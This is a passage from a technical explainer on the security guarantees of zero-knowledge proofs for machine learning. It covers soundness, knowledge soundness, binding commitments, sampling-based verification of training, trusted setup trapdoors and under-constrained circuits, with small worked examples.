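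An honest prover can also fail when the circuit works as intended. Xing and colleagues use the term *partial correctness* for schemes that sometimes reject honest results. Their main examples come from federated learning, in which participants such as the banks train a joint model without pooling their data. To keep out sabotaged contributions, some schemes require each participant to prove that its update passes a test, such as a limit on its size. These tests are based on what harmful updates usually look like, and an honest update can occasionally look the same. If a bank's honest update fails the test, the bank cannot prove the statement "this update passes the test", even if the proof system is perfectly complete for that statement.

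Proofs of ownership have a similar weakness. ZKROWNN, one of the schemes in the survey, lets a model's owner prove that the model contains a secret watermark. The watermarking method has experimental support but no formal guarantee, so a genuine owner might fail to recover the mark. Xing and colleagues describe the chance of error in the federated learning tests as very small, but it may not be equally small for every participant. A bank whose customers differ sharply from those of the other banks is more likely to produce an honest update that looks suspicious, and it may fail the test round after round.

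## What does security against a cheating prover guarantee?

Security protects the client from a company that claims a wrong result. Xing and colleagues define it with a formula much like the one for correctness, except that an adversary, A, now supplies the result and the proof:

Pr[ (PK, VK) ← Setup(T, λ); R ← Execute(T, D); (R′, π′) ← A(PK, T) : R′ ≠ R and Verify(VK, π′, D_pub, R′) > 0 ] ≤ negl(λ)

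R is the result of running the task honestly, and R′ is the result the adversary claims. The adversary wins if R′ differs from R and the verifier accepts R′. Under the formula, no efficient adversary may win with more than negligible probability. An adversary is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter λ. For the three-weight model y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, the honest output on (4, 5) is 6, so a secure scheme should stop the company from convincing the client that the output is 7.

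### Security, soundness and knowledge soundness

Most papers on zero-knowledge proofs define cheating without mentioning an honest result. Soundness concerns false statements, meaning statements with no witness. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) also defines a stronger guarantee called *knowledge soundness*. It means that an efficient adversary cannot get a statement accepted without knowing a witness, even if one exists.

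*State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, gives the standard definition of what it means for a program to know something. The definition uses an *extractor*, an efficient algorithm that can compute a witness when given access to the prover. If an extractor succeeds whenever the prover convinces the verifier, the prover must have had the witness in some form. Groth's extractor has access to the prover's entire internal state, including its random choices. A client sees only the proof, so the weights can stay private even though an extractor exists.

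| Property | How a prover would break it |
|---|---|
| Security (Xing and colleagues) | The verifier accepts a result that differs from the honest one. |
| Soundness | The verifier accepts a statement that has no witness. |
| Knowledge soundness | The verifier accepts a statement, but the extractor cannot get a witness from the prover. |

A proof system's name often indicates which guarantee it offers. Groth calls a short, single-message proof system a SNARG if it is sound and a SNARK if it is knowledge sound. The K stands for "knowledge", and knowledge soundness is very important in zkML.

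### Why soundness is not enough

Without a commitment, the company can justify any output by picking suitable weights. For example, it can claim an output of 7 on (4, 5) by changing its bias from 3 to 4. Soundness does not prevent this, because the claim that some weights give 7 is true. Knowledge soundness does not prevent it either, because the company knows weights that give 7, namely (2, −1, 4).

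A commitment is meant to prevent this by fixing the bias at 3, but a Pedersen commitment can in principle be opened to more than one value. This is easy to check in a small group, such as the powers of 2 with each result replaced by its remainder after division by 23. This group has 11 elements, so exponents start again from 0 after 10. Let h = 2 and g = 13, which equals 2⁷ in this group.

Suppose the company commits to its bias, 3, with the random number 5. The commitment is the remainder when 13³ · 2⁵ is divided by 23, which is 16. But 13⁴ · 2⁹ also leaves a remainder of 16, so the same commitment opens to a bias of 4 with the random number 9. Every other possible bias also has a random number that gives 16. The commitment is therefore *perfectly hiding*, meaning that a client who sees 16 cannot rule out any bias, however much computing power it has.

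The statement "the model inside C gives 7" is therefore formally true, because some weights and random numbers open C and give 7. The same holds for every other output, so soundness doesn't rule out any claimed output. A Verify algorithm that accepted every claim without reading the proof would be perfectly sound for this relation.

### How a binding commitment stops the cheat

To open the commitment to 4, the company has to find the random number 9. Raising the bias by 1 multiplies the commitment by g, which adds 7 to the exponent of h. To cancel this, the company must lower the random number by 7, from 5 to −2, which is equivalent to 9 modulo 11. It can only do this if it knows that g = h⁷. In a group of 11 elements, anyone can find the 7 by trial and error. Real systems use groups with around 2²⁵⁶ elements, where finding that exponent, called a discrete logarithm, would take far too long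 by any published method for ordinary computers.

A commitment is binding if no efficient adversary can find two different values that open it, even if such values exist. Benarroch, Campanelli and colleagues define binding this way in their *Proposal* for standard definitions of proofs about committed data.

Knowledge soundness makes use of this limit on what the company can find. Suppose the company committed to a bias of 3 and later got the client to accept an output of 7:

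1. Since the client accepted, the extractor can get a witness from the company. The witness contains three weights and random numbers that open C, and the weights give 7 on (4, 5).
2. The weights that the company originally committed to give 6 on the same input, so at least one weight must be different.
3. That weight's commitment now has two known openings. In the small group, these might be 3 with 5 and 4 with 9.
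4. Two openings reveal the discrete logarithm. If g = hᵃ, then 3a + 5 and 4a + 9 must leave the same remainder after division by 11, so a = 7.

A company that could cheat in this way efficiently could therefore also compute discrete logarithms efficiently. If nobody can compute them efficiently, no company can feasibly cheat in this way.

The short proof for the three-weight model also shows how an extractor can work. The company sends T, the client replies with a random challenge c, and the company answers with z, which must satisfy hᶻ = T·Dᶜ. The extractor runs the company's program until it has sent T, gives it a challenge c and records the answer z. It then rewinds the program to just after it sent T, gives it a different challenge c′ and records a second answer z′. Dividing one equation by the other gives h^(z − z′) = D^(c − c′), so D equals h to the power (z − z′)/(c − c′). That exponent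 is the secret the company needed to know. A client cannot rewind the company, so it gets only one answer.

Knowledge soundness is still needed if the commitment is not perfectly hiding. A model with seven billion 8-bit weights takes up 56 billion bits, while a typical hash has 256, so vast numbers of possible models must share each hash. Some of them will almost certainly give whatever answer the company wants. Soundness alone would be enough if the commitment could open in only one way, but such a commitment would have to be about as long as the model.

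Binding also connects separate proofs that refer to C, such as a proof of a test score and a later proof of inference. The extractor could get a set of weights from each proof. If the two sets differed, the company would have opened C in two ways, which binding rules out. The sets must therefore be the same, so the test score applies to the model that answered the client. Benarroch and colleagues point out that the two proofs can come from different proof systems. A company could commit to its weights today and use the same commitment years later with a proof system that does not exist yet.

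The same reasoning applies to several rounds of training. Each bank's proof for a round should start from the commitment to the weights that the previous round produced. Otherwise, a bank could prove ten rounds of training that were each valid but did not follow from one another.

### Does the survey's formula capture this?

The formula by Xing and colleagues assumes there is one honest result, R, to compare with the company's claim, R′. Like the 2010 definition, it therefore fails if the company can choose its secret data after seeing the query. If the company picks a bias of 4, the honest result on its weights is 7, so R′ equals R and the formula does not count the claim as cheating.

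Randomness causes the opposite problem, because an honest run can count as cheating under the formula. The language model from the previous section replies "yes", "no" or "maybe" with weights of 5, 3 and 2, so two honest runs give different replies 62% of the time. Suppose the adversary runs the model again honestly and gets R′. Correctness requires the verifier to accept R′, but accepting it violates security whenever R′ differs from R. No scheme can have both properties unless something fixes the random choices.

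Xing and colleagues describe the results of machine learning as "generally non-deterministic". Differences in floating-point rounding add to this non-determinism, which is one reason *ZKBoost* presents a fixed-point version of the training algorithm.

Even a deterministic calculation may not have a unique R, because Xing and colleagues allow the result to be a commitment. For example, a bank might train a model and publish only a commitment to the new weights. In the small group, a bias of 3 gives the commitment 16 with the random number 5, but 9 with the random number 6. Both are honest commitments to the same bias, but they count as different results in the formula.

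The revised formula also assumes an adversary much weaker than the company the client needs protection from. A real company has its own weights, but the revised formula gives the adversary only the proving key and the task, whereas the 2023 version gave it the data.

A badly designed scheme can satisfy the revised formula for this reason. Suppose C is one of the public values and the company must prove that it knows how to open C, but Verify never checks the arithmetic. An outsider who does not know the weights and random numbers cannot produce an acceptable proof, so the formula holds. But the company can open C, so it can attach a valid proof to an output of 7 or any other number. In Groth's definitions, the adversary can receive extra information along with the keys, and it chooses the statement after seeing them.

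Xing and colleagues also give a separate formula for knowledge soundness in their background material, and it contains what looks like a slip. In words, they describe it correctly: an extractor can compute a witness whenever the adversary produces a valid proof. But the event in their formula is

φ ∉ L_R and Vfy(R, σ, φ, π) = 1

where φ is the statement, σ is the public output of the setup and L_R is the set of statements that have a witness. (R here stands for the relation, not for a result.) This event occurs when the verifier accepts a false statement, which is ordinary soundness. The extractor's output, w, does not affect it. In Groth's formula, which theirs otherwise follows closely, the event is

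(φ, w) ∉ R and Vfy(R, σ, φ, π) = 1

Groth's test is whether the extracted witness fits the statement. For the three-weight model, every statement about C has a witness, so the event in the survey's definition can never occur, and a Verify algorithm that accepted everything would satisfy that definition. It would fail Groth's test, because an adversary could claim an output of 7 with an empty proof, and no efficient extractor could find weights that open C and give 7. Both versions of the survey contain this mistake.

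It probably has little effect on the schemes under review, since many use proof systems whose designers proved knowledge soundness in Groth's sense. But Xing and colleagues also write that schemes get their security from the soundness of the proof systems they use. Readers should take "soundness" there to mean knowledge soundness and check that the relation includes a binding commitment.

Benarroch and colleagues give a definition that avoids most of these problems. The secret values must open the commitments and satisfy the prover's claim, as in the relation for the three-weight model, and the proof system must be knowledge sound for both conditions together. This definition needs no R, because a result is acceptable if it satisfies the relation. If the relation describes a deterministic calculation, or fixes any random choices, the company cannot get two different outputs accepted for the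 same commitment and input.

### What does the guarantee rest on?

Each of these guarantees covers only efficient provers. *A Review of zk-SNARKs* (2022) distinguishes *perfect* soundness, under which no proof of a false statement exists, from *computational* soundness, under which such proofs may exist but are too hard to find. It also notes that a proof system cannot be both perfectly sound and perfectly zero-knowledge. SNARKs are usually only computationally sound. Cryptographers call such a system an "argument", although most people who work on zkML say "proof" for both.

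For a scheme that uses Pedersen commitments, the guarantee depends on discrete logarithms being hard to compute. A company with a large quantum computer could compute them and open its old commitments to any weights it liked. The original weights would stay hidden, because perfect hiding does not depend on anyone's computing power.

The security parameter, λ, determines how small a cheating prover's remaining chance of success is. A probability is negligible if it eventually falls faster than 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and so on for every power of λ. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible and 1/λ¹⁰ is not. The definition only describes a trend as λ grows, so a client needs to know the actual parameters to judge whether a particular system is safe.

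In the proof for the three-weight model, this is the chance that the company correctly guesses the client's challenge c in advance. It could then choose z first and calculate T = hᶻ/Dᶜ, which passes the check even when the output is wrong. With 20-bit challenges, a guess would be right about once in a million attempts. That might be acceptable if the client chose each challenge and stopped dealing with the company after one failure.

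In most zkML systems, the company calculates the challenge itself by hashing the statement and T, a method called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The proof is then a single message that anyone can check later. But the company can privately try as many values of T as it likes and show the client only the one that works. A million attempts take almost no time, so 20 bits would be useless. With 128 bits, a company that made 2⁶⁰ attempts, about a billion billion, would have about one chance in 3 × 10²⁰ of finding a forgery.

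That calculation assumes the company cannot predict the hash of T without computing it. To prove security, cryptographers usually treat the hash function as a *random oracle*, an imaginary device that returns a fresh random number for each new input. A real hash function is a fixed, public program, so a proof in the random oracle model is evidence that the design is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that the software is secure.

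Some systems combine proofs in ways that the random oracle model doesn't support. *Praxis* (2026), a paper on a form of encryption built from proof systems, discusses one called SP1, which proves that ordinary programs ran properly. SP1 first makes a proof with a fast method, then uses Groth's system to prove that the first proof was valid, so that the client receives a short proof. The circuit for the second proof has to contain the steps of a real hash function, but the random oracle model treats the hash function as a black box. Proofs in the model therefore don't show that the combination is knowledge sound, and anyone who uses it must assume that it is.

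Groth's own system, usually called Groth16, produces proofs of only three group elements and depends on a different idealisation. Its security proof covers only adversaries that use the group's standard operations, not ones that exploit how a computer represents the group's elements. Groth describes this approach to soundness as "aggressive". *Praxis* assumes that Groth16 is knowledge sound and that whoever ran its trusted setup did so honestly.

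Strong assumptions like these are hard to avoid for short, single-message proofs. Cryptographers prefer *falsifiable* assumptions, which someone could publicly show to be wrong. The hardness of discrete logarithms is falsifiable, because anyone who can compute them can prove it by solving a challenge. The assumption that anyone who produces certain group elements must know a secret behind them is much harder to refute, because no simple test shows that a person does *not* know something. Lipmaa (2023) recounts in *On Black-Box Knowledge-Sound Commit-And-Prove SNARKs* that Gentry and Wichs proved that, under the usual methods of proving security, SNARGs need non-falsifiable assumptions to stay sound when the adversary picks the statement after seeing the keys.

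Interaction is one way to avoid the stronger assumptions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) cites a classical protocol by Kilian that gives short arguments of knowledge and requires only a hash function for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output. But the prover and verifier have to exchange several messages, so the hospital could not make one proof for the patient and the insurer to each check on their own. zkML developers often choose the stronger assumptions so that anyone can check their proofs.

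The security argument may also contain a mistake. Lipmaa's paper shows that FANA, an earlier proof system by Lipmaa and Pavlyk, was flawed, and presents a replacement.

### What does an accepted proof leave open?

If all these assumptions hold, an accepted proof of inference shows that the company knows weights that open C and give the stated output on the stated input. The client may still not know whether C contains the right model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) stress in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that the guarantee is relative to the commitment, not to any outside reference model. If the company committed to a bias of 4 from the start, 7 is the correct output and the proof is valid. An auditor therefore has to vouch for C, and every client should be able to see which C the auditor approved.

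The same applies to secret inputs. In the hospital example, the insurer sees only a commitment to the patient's records. The proof shows that the model gave this diagnosis on the committed records, but not that the records are genuine. A signature from the laboratory that did the tests could help show that they are, provided the relation also checks the signature.

An accepted proof may not come from the party that submits it. Xing and colleagues describe *free-rider attacks*, in which a participant in joint training copies someone else's result to collect the reward without doing the work. Anyone can forward a single-message proof. If one bank copied another's commitments, result and proof, the government's check would pass, even though the copying bank knew nothing about the data. The ordinary definition of knowledge soundness does not rule this out, because it only considers adversaries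 that have not seen other parties' proofs. To prevent a bank from adapting a rival's proof to carry its own name, designers can include the bank's identity and the round number in the statement and use a proof system with *simulation extractability*, a stronger property that covers adversaries that have seen other proofs.

Another gap is that some answers have no proof at all. Gong and colleagues report that zkLLM, a system for language models, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. Few clients would wait that long for a reply. Gong and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the company answers at once and makes a proof later only if an auditor selects that answer. The company can rerun the model to reconstruct the witness, so it does not need to prepare anything in advance.

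How much this protects clients depends on how often the auditor asks for proofs. Suppose the auditor selects each answer with 1% probability, after the company has sent it. A company that gives 100 wrong answers has a 63% chance of being asked for at least one proof it cannot produce. If it gives only one wrong answer, perhaps to the one client it has a reason to deceive, the chance is 1%. The arrangement can deter a company from routinely using a cheaper model, but it does little to protect a client who cares about one particular answer. That client should insist on a proof before acting on it.

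Finally, Gong and colleagues found that a valid proof does not show how much computation the company did to produce the answer.

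## When is security only partial?

Xing and colleagues call a scheme *partially secure* if it falls short of their security definition but still protects the client in its intended setting. Designers usually accept the weaker guarantee to save proving time. Some schemes prove only a random part of the computation, and others prove that the result is good but not how the prover obtained it. A scheme can also lose security by accident if the wrong party runs the setup or a circuit lacks a constraint.

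### How expensive is proving?

The ten-year estimate for proving one run of VGG16 is now mainly of historical interest, because it applies to Groth16 without any optimisation for machine learning, and specialised systems were soon much faster. Xing and colleagues report that vCNN was 18,000 times as fast, which works out at about five hours. A later system, ZENO, cut the time from 6 minutes to 48 seconds.

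VGG16 has 138 million weights, and many language models have billions. The table gives some current proving times from the review by Xia and colleagues, who measured VeriLoRA's time themselves and took the others from the developers. VeriLoRA proves a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| System | Model | What it proves | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
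| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | A generated reply | Up to 86 tokens a minute |
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | One pass over a 2,048-token prompt | 803 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 13 billion weights | One fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens | 327 seconds |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | A generated reply | 53 tokens a second |

The figures are only roughly comparable because the systems differ in hardware, rounding and security level. Attestable's result still stands out, since the company reports proving replies about 37 times as fast as DeepProve for a model more than 100 times as large. If other developers can match that speed, they will have much less reason to accept weaker proofs of inference.

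A proof cannot be generated on a machine with too little memory. Sanjaya and colleagues found that zkGPT's peak memory rose from 240.5 GB for 64 tokens to 532.4 GB for 256. Using more than 16 processor threads did not speed up proving, because the threads were waiting for data from memory. When they split the proof into parts and generated them one at a time, peak memory fell by a factor of up to 8.1. The VeriLoRA step in the table needs 45 GB, so it does not fit on a 40 GB graphics card but runs on an 80 GB one.

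At 327 seconds per step, proving all 1,000 steps of a fine-tuning run would take almost four days, while proving only ten of those steps would take about 55 minutes.

### Checking a random sample of steps

Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *VeriML*, describe a system that proves only a few training steps, which the client picks at random. The client supplies the data and the server trains the model:

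1. The two sides agree on the training procedure and on a random seed that determines which examples the server uses in each step.
2. The server trains the model. After every step it calculates an *identifier*, a short value that depends on the current weights, and at the end it sends the client all the identifiers.
3. The client picks some steps at random.
4. For each one, say step 500, the server proves that weights matching identifier 499, trained on the right examples, give weights matching identifier 500.
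5. If every proof passes, the client pays and receives the model.

The order matters because a server that knew the client's choices in advance could run only those steps. The identifiers also prevent the server from proving step 500 with starting weights it has just made up. Instead of storing the weights from every step, the server can save a few checkpoints and repeat the ordinary training from the nearest earlier one.

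zkMLaaS samples in a similar way, choosing both full passes through the training data and steps within them. Xing and colleagues report that this and its other optimisations make proving about 273 times as fast as using a general-purpose proof system directly. A third scheme, ZKCMP, samples the constraints within a circuit.

Suppose a server claims N steps, forges f of them, and the client checks c. The chance that the client catches at least one forged step is

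1 − C(N − f, c) / C(N, c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For 1,000 steps, this gives:

| Forged steps | Caught with 10 checks | Caught with 100 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.99% |
| 300 | 97% | Over 99.99% |

A server that forges one step and faces ten checks therefore escapes detection 99% of the time. In a scheme with full security, a cheating prover's chance of escaping detection might be 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Raising the security parameter λ makes each proof harder to forge, but it does not remove this difference, because the server needs no proof for a step that nobody checks.

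Checking a random sample of steps, like auditing a random sample of answers by asking for proofs, works much better against cheating on a large scale. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if a server skips 30% of 100,000 steps, 10 checks will catch it with a probability above 95%, and 14 checks with a probability above 99%. The length of the run hardly matters, because detection depends on the proportion of forged steps. If a tenth of the steps in a very long run were forged, 843 checks would reduce the server's chance of escaping detection to below 2⁻¹²⁸. But to be sure of catching a single forged step, the client would have to check every step.

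### When is sampling enough?

Zhao and colleagues assume a server that is "malicious but rational", which cheats only if cheating is profitable. Suppose the server charges $1,000 for 1,000 steps, and each step costs it 80 cents to run. If the client checks ten steps, skipping one step saves the server 80 cents but gives it a 1% chance of losing the whole fee, an expected loss of $10. Skipping 100 steps saves $80, but the expected loss is about $650. A server that only wants to save on computation should therefore run every step, even though the client would probably miss a single skipped one.

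Random checks give little protection when the server can gain a lot by forging a single step. It could train honestly for 999 steps, then replace the weights at step 1,000 with those of a model that contains a hidden backdoor. The first 999 steps would pass any check, and ten random checks would miss the forged one 99% of the time. Sampling is therefore a sensible way to deter a server from charging for work it skipped, but a client worried about sabotage needs a proof of every step or separate evidence about the final model.

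The client also has to pick the steps itself. If the server picked them by hashing its identifiers, as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, it could alter a forged identifier and hash again until the sample missed every forged step. With 100 forged steps out of 1,000, about 35% of samples miss them all, so the server would need about three attempts on average. Because the client picks the steps, a third party such as an insurer can't know that the choice was random, so sampled proofs are unconvincing to it.

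Some random checks have only a negligible chance of missing an error. VeriML also uses one of these, Freivalds's algorithm, to check matrix multiplications. To test whether AB = C, the circuit multiplies both sides by a random vector r and checks that A(Br) = Cr, which takes much less work than computing AB. The server must fix C before it learns r. If a single entry of C is wrong, the two sides differ by the error times one entry of r. They agree only if that entry is 0, which in a 254-bit field has a chance of about 1 in 2²⁵⁴. The chance is this small because every entry of C affects the result, whereas checking a sample of training steps leaves the other steps unchecked.

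VeriML's detection rates also depend on its identifiers being binding, but they are not. Hashing every weight inside the circuit would take a lot of computation, so VeriML multiplies the weights by random coefficients, adds up the results and hashes only the total. With coefficients 3 and 5, the weights (2, 1) give 11, but so do (7, −2). The server has to know the coefficients to calculate its identifiers, so it can easily find other weights with the same total. The security proof treats such a match as very unlikely, which would be true only if the server chose its false weights without regard to the coefficients. Hashing all the weights would solve the problem but take more computation.

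The protocol has another gap at the end. The server encrypts the trained model and the client pays for the key, but nothing proves that the encrypted model is the one the server trained. Zhao and colleagues assume that a server that has done the work has no reason to deliver a fake. Proving the encryption would take a lot of computation. They calculate that a small network with 128 hidden neurons would need 25,408 blocks of encryption, which comes to about 356 million constraints at the rate they cite. They suggest instead proving that the delivered model reaches a certain accuracy on a small test set.

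### Proving the result instead of the process

Some results are easy to check without following the steps that led to them. Otti, a compiler by Angel and colleagues, uses this for optimisation problems. Xing and colleagues report that Otti can prove a solution optimal in under 100 milliseconds, four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.

For example, a factory makes x units of one product and y of another, and wants to maximise its profit, 3x + 2y. It can make at most four units in total and at most two of the first product, so x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 2. A solver returns x = 2 and y = 2, for a profit of 10. To prove that this plan is optimal, the solver also supplies two multipliers, 2 and 1. Multiplying the first limit by 2 and adding the second gives 3x + 2y ≤ 10, so no permitted plan can earn more than 10. The circuit needs only a few multiplications and comparisons to confirm this.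 The multipliers are called a dual solution, and problems of this kind, known as linear programs, have one whenever they have an optimal plan.

Otti proves that the plan satisfies the limits and that no better plan exists. Xing and colleagues class it as partially secure because it does not show that the result came from the prescribed computation, but that is not part of the statement being proved. If a cheating solver returned x = 1 and y = 3, with a profit of 9, no multipliers could show that 9 was the maximum. A sound proof system would reject the claim except with negligible probability, so Otti's security for this statement can be complete.

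It can even satisfy the survey's formula, under which the adversary wins only by getting a result other than the honest one accepted. The factory has exactly one optimal plan, so any result that passes must be the honest one. If the profit were x + y instead, the plans (2, 2) and (1, 3) would both earn the maximum of 4. A solver could then return one plan when the prescribed method would have found the other, which would count as cheating under the formula even though the factory's profit would be the same.

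Whether the label "partially secure" is fair depends on what the client wants to know. The factory wants a good plan, however the solver found it. A client that pays by the hour also wants to know that the solver did the computation, rather than guessing the answer or copying it from someone working on the same problem. Xing and colleagues have this kind of client in mind when they warn of free-rider attacks.

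In machine learning, it is harder to decide what counts as proof of a good result. Otti also covers models trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error. Otti checks properties of the gradient, the slope of the error, at the final weights. If the error function is convex, or bowl-shaped, a gradient of zero proves that the weights are optimal, but a neural network's error function usually isn't convex. For example, a model with one weight w and the error (w² − 1)² has a gradient of zero at w = 0, where the error is 1, but the error is 0 at w = 1 and w = −1. A verifier could therefore accept a sound proof that the gradient is zero even though the model is bad.

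Ruckel and colleagues prove a weaker claim, for linear regression. The standard formula for the best weights includes the inverse of a matrix, which takes a lot of computation in a circuit. Their prover supplies an approximate inverse and shows that it is close enough to the true one. To take an example with single numbers, the inverse of 7 is 0.142857…, and the prover supplies 0.143. The circuit multiplies 7 by 0.143, gets 1.001, and checks that this is within, say, 0.002 of 1.

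Here "partial" fits better, because the prover can choose any value within the tolerance. How far off that value can be depends on the data. With the same tolerance, the prover's inverse of 7 can be off by only about 0.0003, but its inverse of 0.01 can be off by 0.2. The same can happen with matrices, so a client needs to know how much error the tolerance allows in the final weights. The proof can be fully sound for the statement "the inverse passes this test" and still leave the prover more freedom than the client expected.

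Xia and colleagues recently applied the same idea to large language models. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how many training steps produced the model. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token input, proving the operations that zkLLMPoT covers takes 131 seconds, well under half the time VeriLoRA needs for one fine-tuning step. The proof gives no evidence about how the company trained the model or on what data.

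### Who ran the setup?

Xing and colleagues mark the security of six schemes with a question mark. Four are by Fan and colleagues (ValidCNN, VeriCNN, psvCNN and an unnamed scheme), one is by Buyukates and colleagues, and the last is zkTI. All six use a proof system that needs a trusted setup, and let the prover run the setup.

Whoever runs the setup can keep its trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder forge proofs. In simplified terms, Groth16 turns a circuit into an equation between polynomials and tests it at one secret point, which the setup picks at random and publishes only in disguised form. Suppose a false claim amounts to saying that x² and 5x − 6 are the same polynomial. They agree only at x = 2 and x = 3, so in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, a random test point would almost certainly show that they differ. But a prover who knows that the secret point is 3 can deliberately choose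 these two polynomials, and the false claim will pass because both equal 9 at that point.

The trapdoor also lets its holder run Sim, which makes convincing proofs without a witness. A company with the trapdoor could use Sim to prove that the three-weight model gives 7 on (4, 5). The binding commitment and the circuit's constraints would not prevent this, because Sim bypasses both.

A setup run by the prover creates a different problem from partial security. A prover that kept the trapdoor can forge as many proofs as it likes. The client cannot check whether the prover deleted it, so it cannot calculate its chance of catching a cheating prover the way it can with sampling.

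This can be fixed without a new proof system. If there is only one client, it can run the setup itself, as VeriML's client does. If a hospital makes one proof for both a patient and an insurer, and the insurer runs the setup, the patient may worry that the insurer will pass the trapdoor to the hospital. Xing and colleagues say that several verifiers should run the setup together. Each participant contributes a secret, and nobody can forge proofs unless all of them collude. With Groth16, they have to repeat the setup for every new circuit.

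An unsafe assumption can also weaken a scheme's security. Xing and colleagues give no credit for security to zkFL, a scheme for proving that a server combined the participants' models properly, because its threat model leaves out a server that replays old results. They also fault FaaS for trusting participants to report their predictions honestly.

### Circuits with missing constraints

Even with the right relation and an honest setup, a programming mistake can let a cheating prover pass verification. A circuit is *under-constrained* if it accepts values that the intended computation cannot produce.

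Takahashi and colleagues took their example, a halving circuit, from a published library whose version has this fault. For an input x and a claimed half y, the circuit checks only that the remainder, b = x − 2y, is 0 or 1. In a field of 11 elements, half of 7 should be 3, with remainder 1. But the circuit also accepts 9, with remainder 0, because 7 − 18 = −11, which equals 0 in this field. To rule out such answers, it must also check that 2y + b, computed as an ordinary whole number, is less than 11.

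A similar mistake in the lender's circuit would let the lender approve or reject anyone it liked and still produce a valid proof. The circuit divides 36,480 by 256 to restore the scale. If it rounds down, the correct quotient is 142, with a remainder of 128, and the lender rejects the applicant. The circuit must check that the remainder lies between 0 and 255. Without that check, the lender could claim a quotient of 150 and a remainder of −1,920, because 150 × 256 − 1,920 is also 36,480.

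Division by zero can also let a wrong result pass. Circuits often test a division z = a/b by checking that zb = a. If a and b are both 0, every value of z passes. *Towards Fuzzing Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits* (Chaliasos, Al-Fath and Donaldson, 2025) describes a circuit for elliptic-curve arithmetic with this flaw. VeriML uses the same check for the division in softmax, a function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, so a circuit like this has to rule out a zero divisor.

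Such bugs are fairly common. Takahashi and colleagues searched 452 real circuits and found 85 bugs, of which 59 were previously unknown and some were over-constrained circuits. They also cite an under-constrained circuit in zkSync, a system for processing cryptocurrency transactions, that put $1.9 billion at risk. Chaliasos and colleagues found 13 bugs in a single library for proving facts about text.

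Mistakes can also come from the developer's tools. Most developers write their circuits in a special programming language, and a *toolchain* of compilers and libraries converts the program into constraints. In *Lie to Me*, Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues (2026) tested four toolchains (Circom, Corset, Gnark and Noir) and found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness.

Ordinary tests tend to miss these bugs because an under-constrained circuit handles every honest run correctly. Watzinger and colleagues therefore build false runs out of honest ones. One of their Noir programs multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by the input and returns 123 if the result is the curve's zero point and 42 otherwise, so input 0 should give 123 and input 1 should give 42. Noir's library constrained the coordinates of the result but not the flag that indicated whether it was zero. The researchers combined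 the input and coordinates from the run on 1 with the flag and output from the run on 0, and Noir accepted the combination as a valid run that gave 123 on input 1. Noir's developers have since fixed the bug.

Changing values at random rarely exposes a soundness failure, because a random change usually breaks some other constraint and the circuit rejects it. The researchers instead mixed pairs of runs that differed in only one use of one input. Given the same testing time, a rival tool that tests only honest runs found none of the soundness failures these mixtures exposed. None of the four toolchains is specific to machine learning, but a zkML developer who used one would inherit its bugs.

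The proof system itself can have faults that studying circuits would not reveal. Takahashi and colleagues mention Frozen Heart, a vulnerability caused by insecure implementations of the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. In 2025, cryptographers also showed that a prover can exploit the heuristic to prove false statements for some specially designed circuits, even when the software has no mistakes.

Proving takes a lot of computation, which gives developers a reason to remove constraints. This is risky, but it can be safe if the constraints are redundant. zkML frameworks build circuits from standard components, each of which includes every check it might need on its own, and many of these checks become redundant when the components are combined. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds and removes them.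 On circuits from two frameworks, ezkl and zkml, it removed 25.5% of the constraints on average and 48.7% at most. Proving time fell by 33.4% on average and by up to 72.8%. Existing optimisers removed at most 0.4% of the constraints, because they do not detect checks that the rest of the circuit already implies.

Removing two checks can be unsafe even when either one could be removed alone. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10 and checks that x and y both lie between 0 and 10. Either check is redundant, because the equation and the other check imply it. If both are removed, x = 50 and y = −40 will pass. Xue and colleagues avoid this by recording which constraints justify each removal and refusing any removal whose justification depends, directly or indirectly, on the check being removed.

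The method guarantees that the smaller circuit accepts nothing the original would have rejected, so, unlike sampling, it saves time without giving a prover any new opportunity to cheat. But if the original circuit was under-constrained, the smaller one will be too.

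## What does privacy cover, and against whom?

Zero-knowledge limits only what a proof reveals. The public values the proof refers to, such as the model's answers, may reveal a great deal by themselves, so Xing and colleagues' 2025 definition of privacy covers them too.

### The simulator

The standard definition of zero-knowledge uses a *simulator* (Sim in the survey's 2023 definition), an efficient algorithm that doesn't have the witness. The client learns nothing new from a proof if the simulator could have made one that looks the same.

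The proof for the three-weight model, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3, has a simple simulator. The company shows that it knows the secret s in D = hˢ by sending T = hᵏ, receiving a challenge c and returning z = k + cs. The client then checks that hᶻ = T·Dᶜ. For example, in the group of 11 elements formed by the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 23, if h = 2 and s = 3, then D = 8. If the company picks k = 5, then T = 9. For the challenge c = 4, it calculates 5 + 4·3 = 17 and returns z = 6, the remainder after division by 11.

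The simulator knows D but not s. It picks c and z at random, then calculates T = hᶻ/Dᶜ, the only value that will pass. With c = 4 and z = 6, this gives T = 18/2 = 9, so the simulator has produced the same three numbers as the company. Each of the 121 possible pairs of c and z is equally likely in a real run and in a simulated one, so the proof is *perfectly* zero-knowledge. Many systems offer only *computational* zero-knowledge, where real and simulated proofs may differ but no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

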